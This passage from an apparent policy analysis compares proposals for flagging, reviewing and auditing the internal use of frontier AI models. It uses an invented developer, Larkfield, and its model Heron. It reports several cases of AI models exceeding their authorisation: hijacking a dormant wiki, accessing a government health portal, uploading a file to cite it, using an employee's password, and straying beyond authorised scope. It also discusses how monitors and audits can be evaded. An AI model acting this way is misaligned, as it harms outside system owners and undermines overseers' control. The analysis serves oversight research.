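The papers disagree most about which models to cover. Delaney and colleagues would cover a system if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. They consider it usually enough to report on the riskiest system. Charnock and colleagues would cover every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. If Larkfield eventually released Heron to everyone and still used the same version to write training code, Charnock and colleagues would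 still cover it, but Delaney and colleagues probably would not unless staff had wider access or weaker filters. The broader scope seems better for research models, because an error in training code can affect the next model whether or not customers can use the current one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope than either. It applies to models the company has released, and "in some cases" to internal ones, with respect to risks from a model getting around oversight. That wording would not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model.

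The proposed timetables are more alike. Delaney and colleagues would give a developer 14 days to update its report when a change or serious incident undermines its previous argument for safety, and would require a quarterly report regardless. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want companies to report new privileged uses that the previous argument already covers. They concede that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports or file them improperly, and that "significant change" still needs a definition.

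Neither timetable can replace a flag. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and fourteen days is a third of that time. A report that arrives two weeks after a risky change comes too late to prevent the first accident, though it can still correct the company's practice.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders also cannot easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This is optimistic, since the record exposes a false statement only if someone finds evidence against it.

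### Safety cases

Even when the answers in a filing are accurate, the reviewer may have to work out whether together they show that the system is safe. A safety case makes that argument explicit. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development decisions, including those about training and fine-tuning.

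Suppose that in July Larkfield claims its engineers can use Heron for three months with little risk of it reaching the internet. It argues that Heron can connect to only two servers, that neither has a route outside, and that the monitor would catch an attempt to create one. Its evidence is a network test, a week in which Larkfield instructed Heron to try to escape, and the monitor's results on planted violations. If a reviewer finds a third server, the argument fails, even if the rest of the evidence is good. The password incident in August would also require a new safety case, because Larkfield had assumed that Heron would stay within its permissions.

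In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

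Unlike documentation, a safety case claims that the safeguards are sufficient. Larkfield could document all its safeguards without making that claim, and a reviewer would then have nothing definite to reject.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should use saved versions from frontier runs to look for weaknesses in their containment. They should also keep transcripts of agents' work in storage that nobody can later edit, and have a monitoring system that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. Tests with a saved version provide evidence before training continues, but that evidence becomes less reliable as the model improves.

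The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, so they would not require a safety case for the engineers' use of Heron. OpenAI has since reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

A company can gather evidence while its main project is paused. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Smaller runs are a practical answer to the objection that nobody can argue for the safety of a model that does not exist yet, though they may not reveal behaviour that appears only in the larger run.

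Developers must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Delaney and colleagues would ask whether internal use adds meaningful risk compared with publicly available AI systems and other tools. That standard is practical, since banning a model would achieve little if anyone could download an equivalent. But it weakens whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that a company may excuse its internal rules by pointing to a rival's worse ones. A protocol could avoid this by setting some fixed limits, such as a ban on live internet access during frontier training, which OpenAI now considers the responsible approach.

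### How filing fails

The easiest way to defeat the purpose of a filing is to write it vaguely. "Heron has limited network access and standard safeguards apply" would be true of almost any model. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for lists and numbers, and by returning any filing that omits them without explaining why. The five-day deadline should keep running while the project lead corrects the filing. Otherwise, the lead could gain extra time by submitting a vague first draft.

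A late flag is harder to fix. If Larkfield has already promised Heron to customers and assigned 300 engineers to it, a hold would break a contract and leave the engineers idle. Managers would then use the filing to defend a decision they have already made. For planned work, the software that grants a model new permissions could block them until the project has a flag number. Staff could still file too late to influence the plan, but they could no longer start work before filing.

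Employees may also keep quiet because they fear for their project. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them do so anonymously. Such whistleblower protection helps someone who fears dismissal more than an engineer who expects a flag to delay two years of colleagues' work. On a small team, everyone may also guess who raised the flag. Automatic flags take some of this pressure off individuals. Larkfield could also avoid judging project leads by how few flags they raise, because a low number may only mean that they have stopped looking for risks.

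Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) caution in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues have the same worry about public reports on internal governance. A protocol can reduce the incentive to test less by specifying the tests in advance and treating a missing result as a reason for a hold.

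Even after finding a problem, a company may take months to tell anyone outside. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misalignment. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so the company had known about each case for 38 to 114 days. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite it as a source. This appears to be an incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to publish it. The company conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

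Definitions can also delay disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew about the hijacking but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Larkfield's rules would require someone to flag the episode, whatever its category, because an agent took control of a site without permission.

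An OpenAI model accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew, so a faster filing rule would not have shortened that part of the delay, though better monitoring might have. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to disclose the access, depending on when in August it found out.

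California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case and started when OpenAI became aware, the company would have met it only if it found out on or after 26 August. But the law concerns reports to the state, and it is unclear whether the access would count as a critical safety incident. An industry protocol could require the developer to notify the owner of any outside system that its model enters without permission. Larkfield might have to do so within 24 hours of finding out, even if it cannot yet explain what happened, because the owner may need to change passwords or preserve logs long before the developer finishes its investigation.

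### What each audience should see

A filing detailed enough for a reviewer could help a competitor copy Heron or a thief steal it. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest sending different information to different recipients. Governments would receive details of training runs, including the model's design, data and computation. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details. Only developers that contribute information would receive it from others.

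The two categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A better alignment method is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful and so be a trade secret. Removing the developer's name from an incident report offers some protection, though readers may still recognise the developer from the tests it used.

Researchers disagree more sharply about security details. Kolt and colleagues would share the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, with other developers and outside experts. Delaney and colleagues would put detailed information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide. They also point out that a misbehaving model might read whatever the company discloses. Other firms can learn from a flaw that Larkfield has already fixed, but they rarely need details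 of its current defences, so the annex seems the safer place for those.

To review the August password incident, the reviewers would need the complete logs, Heron's permissions and the monitor's settings. Within the limits of competition law, other developers would need to know how Heron obtained the password, which safeguard failed and how Larkfield fixed it, but not Heron's design or release date. The public could receive a short account of what happened, any harm, how Larkfield discovered the incident and what it did next. According to ITPro, OpenAI's framework for published reports includes similar information.

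OpenAI is also willing to publish before it has fully corrected the behaviour. This warns other companies earlier, but it may tell attackers about a weakness they can still exploit. Larkfield could give the reviewers the full account immediately, tell the public that an incident has occurred, and withhold the method until it has a fix. The reviewers would need to set a final date for publishing the method, or a difficult repair could delay publication indefinitely.

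## Reviewing flagged work: who decides and with what power

Larkfield's safety officer must pass every flag to the reviewers within 24 hours, but the procedure does not yet specify who the reviewers are or what they can do. Colleagues of the Heron team could start reviewing the same afternoon, but their employer wants Heron finished. Government officials, who have no stake in Heron, may need weeks to get access to it.

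### Five kinds of reviewer

An internal committee consists of employees from outside the project, like the research leaders who ended Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer's systems and staff, similar to an employee's. A hired auditor does a defined job under contract and then leaves. An industry body, such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could review its members' work with its own staff. A government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models on the public's behalf.

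The ratings below are rough, and those for the industry body are guesses, because the planned one has no record yet.

| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Full | High, with knowledge of the company's own systems | Low | Hours or days | Strong |
| Embedded evaluator | Wide, within agreed terms | High, but few people have it | Medium, since the company issues the invitation | Days, once inside | Medium |
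| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract lists | Varies by firm | Low to medium, since the company chooses and pays | Weeks or months | Medium |
| Industry body | Whatever members accept | Could compare several developers | Medium, since members fund it | Unknown | Weak if rivals' staff take part |
| Government institute | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | Strongest on national security | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Weeks or months | Strong, if it handles classified material |

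Good access doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the 27 June alarm but let the run continue. An outsider might have asked why the agents were exchanging messages at all.

Companies worry that independent evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October, lists two precautions under discussion. Company employees would watch evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The ban on simultaneous work seems reasonable for individuals. The observers would do more harm, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a colleague's mistake while someone from management listens.

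Larkfield could have its internal committee impose urgent holds, embedded evaluators check the evidence, and people with no stake in Heron hear appeals. This division only works if the evaluators can see enough to contradict the committee.

### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of developers. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not it favors the developer. For example, an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

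The levels depend partly on how much of a model an auditor can inspect. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model requests and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes all of them, including the weights.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
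| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous hacking ability | Practice that differs from the documents, hidden training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
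| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No training run above an agreed size went unreported | Tampering with the monitoring, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

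At AAL-1, an auditor could switch off Heron's safety filters and repeat the hacking test, but would take Larkfield's word that Heron can reach only two servers. At AAL-2, the auditor would interview engineers and read a sample of the network logs, and might find a third server if it appeared in the sample. At AAL-3, the auditor would probably notice if Larkfield were training a second, unreported Heron. AAL-4 is for cases where Larkfield has falsified the logs.

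Brundage and colleagues also describe "abstraction errors", in which an audit is accurate about the part examined but misleads readers about the company as a whole. Larkfield might submit a well-behaved version of Heron while its researchers use another version without filters. An engineer might give Heron a new tool the day after the audit. Heron might refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry it out as one step of a longer task. Larkfield might also guard its public service well but store the weights carelessly.

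In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it, and made it the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

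METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, which covered the danger of a model undermining the company from within, has been cited as an example of an early AAL-1 audit. According to METR (2025), the evaluators saw an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and evidence for its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. The evaluators saw far more than the public did, but they still had to take Anthropic's word for the checklist.

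### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which outsiders can't examine by sending requests to a model.

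Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October, however, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October one of those people thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

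A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but a bank cannot choose its regulator.

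OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The published terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have company laptops, office space and about the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | Its findings, without a company veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. |
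| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. | Only what Anthropic approves. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with agreed models, data and periods, and can talk to approved employees. | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. | Its own conclusions, subject to redactions, but no results about internal-only models. |

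Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about models subverting human control: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

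Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access in its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

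The limits on conversations with OpenAI employees could keep important information out of what Apollo publishes. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. If an engineer tells them that a team ignored an alarm, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers will not learn what information is missing.

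Employees may also be afraid to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, says that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the internal records. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

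Evaluators' funding varies as much as their access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies have provided access and free use of their models. OpenAI does not pay Transluce either, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to the same report, which was published in The Information and relayed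 by Mowshowitz.

Evaluators whom a company doesn't pay have less reason to please it, but donations may not fund enough of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company pay at AAL-3, and that terms at every level stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Larkfield and its competitors could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators. An evaluator could then criticise Heron without losing anything if Larkfield objected.

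METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. It appears to meet the AAL-2 standard for access in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but it falls short of AAL-3 because evaluators may not see the model architecture. The Transluce pilot has the short duration of AAL-1 but includes some documents that belong to AAL-2. These published terms cover what evaluators may see and say, but none of them lets an evaluator stop the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

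### The voluntary federal review

A government could give a review more weight, but under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers submit new models for review voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft framework for reviewing models to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. The details of the process were not yet public at the time of that report.

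The three companies know better than most officials what a reviewer can test in a given time. They would also benefit from an easy review, and smaller developers and the public had no comparable chance to edit the draft. Under the framework, companies would submit a model before its public release, so the review could miss earlier use inside the company.

CAISI is an obvious candidate to carry out the technical work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards standards and innovation. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the policy institute CEPA, thought companies would trust it more because its parent agency is not a regulator. For the same reason, CAISI probably couldn't force Larkfield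 to hand over Heron's logs if the company refused.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head. His departure became public on 20 July. The vacancy makes it harder for the centre to negotiate access with large companies or defend an unwelcome finding, though it doesn't prove that the technical staff are too few or too weak.

The number of staff a reviewer needs depends on the depth of the review. Two people could handle the 24 full reviews in the invented example, which took 72 weeks of work. If each review instead took as much work as Apollo's pilot, which occupied six people for four months, the 24 reviews would take 576 person-months, or 48 people working all year. At the AAL-2 price, they would cost at least $24 million. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, so the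 industry could more easily afford these reviews than find 48 qualified people with no ties to the companies.

CAISI might do better to focus on questions only it can answer. A government knows which attacks hostile states already carry out and which systems they target, so it can judge whether Heron's hacking ability would give them something new. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 will probably need government involvement for this kind of information, and for legitimacy and enforcement.

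### Advice, conditions, hold or veto

Besides imposing conditions or a hold, reviewers could give advice, which Larkfield would be free to ignore. They could also veto the work, which would forbid it with no promise that any repair would change the decision.

Lewis, writing while the administration was still considering federal review, favoured reviewers who could advise but not block a release. He would let companies decide which models to submit and penalise them afterwards if they failed to submit one that needed review. He wanted development to remain unrestricted because he thought the dangers were hypothetical and obstacles to investment were the greater risk. His case has some merit, since a company will share information more readily with a reviewer who cannot block its product. But a company is least likely to follow advice when it has the most to lose by doing so. After the events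 of July, it is also difficult to call all the dangers hypothetical.

If reviewers with veto power misread a test, Larkfield could lose a model that took a year to build. That risk may make reviewers hesitate to use the veto, or lead Larkfield to hide anything that could provoke it. A temporary hold is easier to justify on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken one delays the model by only days or weeks.

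Larkfield's reviewers should therefore be able to set conditions and impose a hold, and any veto should come from the people who hear appeals. Where the reviewers can only advise, Larkfield could at least be required to record its reasons for rejecting their advice in a signed explanation to the board. Lewis asked whether a company could ignore the result of a review. The explanation would not prevent that, but it would identify who chose to go ahead.

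### A 30-day review

In June, Larkfield asks again for permission to give Heron to 300 engineers. The reviewers have 30 days to decide, and until they do, only the small group approved in May may use Heron. A weaker model produced the violations planted for the May filing, so this time the reviewers have Heron produce them.

| Days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A reviewer checks that the filing is complete and sends it to full review. |
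| 3–5 | Reviewers inspect permissions and network routes, and interview engineers without their managers. |
| 6–12 | In the first round of tests, reviewers repeat the hacking tests and plant 50 violations. The monitor catches 41. |
| 13–14 | Larkfield receives the results and may correct factual errors. |
| 15–19 | Larkfield improves the monitor. |
| 20–25 | In the second round, reviewers plant 50 new violations. The monitor catches 48. |
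| 26–27 | Larkfield comments on the draft decision. |
| 28–29 | Reviewers settle the conditions and record any disagreement among themselves. |
| 30 | The reviewers approve wider use, on condition that Larkfield monitors every session. |

The second round needs new violations because Larkfield might otherwise tune the monitor to the nine it missed. Even then, 50 attempts is a small sample. A score of 48 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, so the monitor could still miss one violation in seven. Larkfield therefore has good reason to begin with 300 engineers rather than the whole company.

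Larkfield uses nine of the 30 days for its repair and its two sets of comments. If the repair takes eight days instead of five, the reviewers should get three more days. Otherwise Larkfield could shorten the second round of tests by working slowly.

Thirty days leaves no time to negotiate access. AAL-2 audits take months, and even the short Transluce pilot lasts six weeks. Reviewers can finish in 30 days only if they already have accounts, know the company's systems and have signed confidentiality terms. This favours embedded evaluators over auditors whom Larkfield hires after a flag. The short timetable also means that a review should answer a narrow question, such as whether these engineers can use this version of Heron on these computers, rather than whether Heron is safe in general.

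#### If the reviewers miss the deadline

A protocol must specify in advance whether a project may proceed if reviewers miss their deadline. In the invented industry, nine of the 24 projects in full review need restraint. If reviewers miss the deadline for eight typical projects, automatic approval would let three dangerous ones go ahead on average, while continuing the hold would delay five harmless ones. The delay does much less harm if the danger is a stolen model or an attack on another company's servers.

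Approval by default would also reward Larkfield for answering questions late, but the hold needs a time limit. After ten extra days, the case could pass automatically to the appeal panel, which would have another ten days to decide on the evidence available. The existing restrictions would remain in force, so the small group could keep working while the other engineers waited.

#### Appeals

Larkfield should be able to appeal if a decision rests on a mistake of fact, sets an impossible condition or involves a reviewer with a conflict of interest. The hold would continue during the appeal, because a successful appeal could not undo a theft of weights that happened in the meantime. No one who took part in the original decision should sit on the appeal panel. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions,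 and the two comment periods in the calendar provide that chance.

A reviewer who disagrees with an approval should also be able to appeal. If only Larkfield can appeal, the panel will see excessive holds but not reckless approvals. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes a version of this right. Disputes about access or redactions can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything Transluce can't publish.

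#### When the model changes

An approval covers a particular setup, and Heron will keep changing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Larkfield's July approval might list the version of Heron, its tools, its two permitted servers, the monitor's settings and the limit of 300 users. If an engineer connected a third server, the approval would lapse until the reviewers examined the new route. They would not have to repeat the hacking tests unless the model had changed.

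Small updates are harder to handle, since a developer may change a model's instructions or filters many times a week. Automated checks could compare Heron's behaviour with that of the approved version every day and trigger a review when the difference exceeded a set limit. Reviewers could also carry out a full review every few months, whatever the checks found. The documents under review can change too. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) committed to publishing an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

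### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes stop their own products. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In other words, it did things its instructions or permissions did not allow, as Heron did when it used an employee's password.

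The decision is evidence that an internal review can sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI cancelled the release even though it had set a date and was worried about competitors. Yet it had let its evaluations continue after the alarm of 27 June. It may have learned from the breach, or responded to new scrutiny from regulators and journalists. A planned release also gives senior leaders a clear decision to make, whereas an alarm during a test usually goes to whoever is on call. These explanations could all be true, and one cancelled release isn't enough to choose between them.

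An outsider judging the decision would need to know how often the model went beyond its scope and how serious those cases were. They would also need to know whether OpenAI set the pass mark before the tests, who made the decision, and what would have to change for the model to be released. OpenAI controls all of this information. The public also can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra with models that behaved similarly and passed. If OpenAI had approved four such models and stopped the fifth, publicizing only the fifth would make its review look stricter than it was.

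A company that shelves a model's release can still use the model internally. The terms of the Transluce pilot barred evaluators from publishing results about a model that OpenAI kept entirely inside the company, although they could report them to the Safety and Security Committee. If GPT-6.1 Astra were among the models they examined, the decision not to release it would also keep their findings about it from the public. A protocol could close this gap by requiring a short public notice of every hold, with the reason, the uses it covers and the conditions for lifting it. In GPT-6.1 Astra's case, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI's own staff could still use the model.

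## Turning company rules into a common standard

Larkfield wrote its own triggers and deadlines, so they bind no other company. A competitor could train an equally capable model under looser rules and never file a flag. A common standard would give both companies the same duties, and companies' safety frameworks already contain much of the text for one.

### What safety frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It checks each framework for nine elements.

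| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

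A standard limited to what all 12 companies already promise would contain deployment safeguards, some accountability and an update procedure. It would have no thresholds or conditions for stopping, so nothing in it would require a review. The six frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are a better starting point because they contain all nine elements on METR's list. But the list has no separate entry for notifying an outside reviewer, so a flag-and-review standard would have to make that duty explicit.

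The counts show whether a framework addresses a subject, not how firmly it binds the company. METR includes xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, although xAI's policy describes them as thresholds it "may utilize". *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that these had "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

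The frameworks also cover different dangers. Suppose that Heron, in a controlled test, persuades far more people of a false belief than earlier models did. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, so the company would have to compare the result with its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which it thinks a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks in METR's comparison did not list manipulation, so they would not have required either company to respond to the same result, though staff could still have chosen to. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its framework.

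Companies that track the same danger may measure it from different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's public model already gave the same help as Heron, that would not change Heron's result under OpenAI's baseline, but a company using Meta's wording could argue that Heron added little. The fixed date therefore suits a common standard better.

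Companies' duties can also start at different times. If a half-trained Heron reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI's framework would require safeguards during development, regardless of the company's release plans. In its framework, Amazon commits to "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, but METR found no condition in it for halting development.

### From an industry forum to a testing body

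Companies have worked together on safety standards since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to develop tests and benchmarks and build a public library of solutions. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*.

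The Frontier Model Forum now describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices and supports standards, advances research, and helps people share information. None of this work requires members to submit models for review. Larkfield could join, learn from other members' tests, and still start training Heron without telling anyone.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 a body that would test AI models itself. According to the South African news site TechCentral, the US government would back the body and AI companies would fund it, much as brokers fund FINRA. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from agents.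 At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis made his proposal a month after a chaotic intervention by the US government. In June, the commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. Under Hassabis's plan, a published protocol would have governed tests before release, and a managed process would have dealt with flaws found later. Companies would gain some predictability, but as TechCentral points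 out, the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the protocol.

The words "up to 30 days" set a maximum but no minimum, so Larkfield could hand over Heron the day before its launch and still comply. Even the full 30 days might be too few. A review that began 30 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have started on 8 March, when staff had already been using the model widely for 12 days.

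The proposal's scope is also uncertain. Hassabis would apply the rules to every frontier-class model, open or closed and from any country, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. A start-up that built a frontier-class model would fall under both the rule and the exemption. He also did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected that compliance would be voluntary. He argued that the standards of international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis's later stage, in which a model must pass the test to enter the American market, would meet Wheeler's objection only if the government made the test compulsory.

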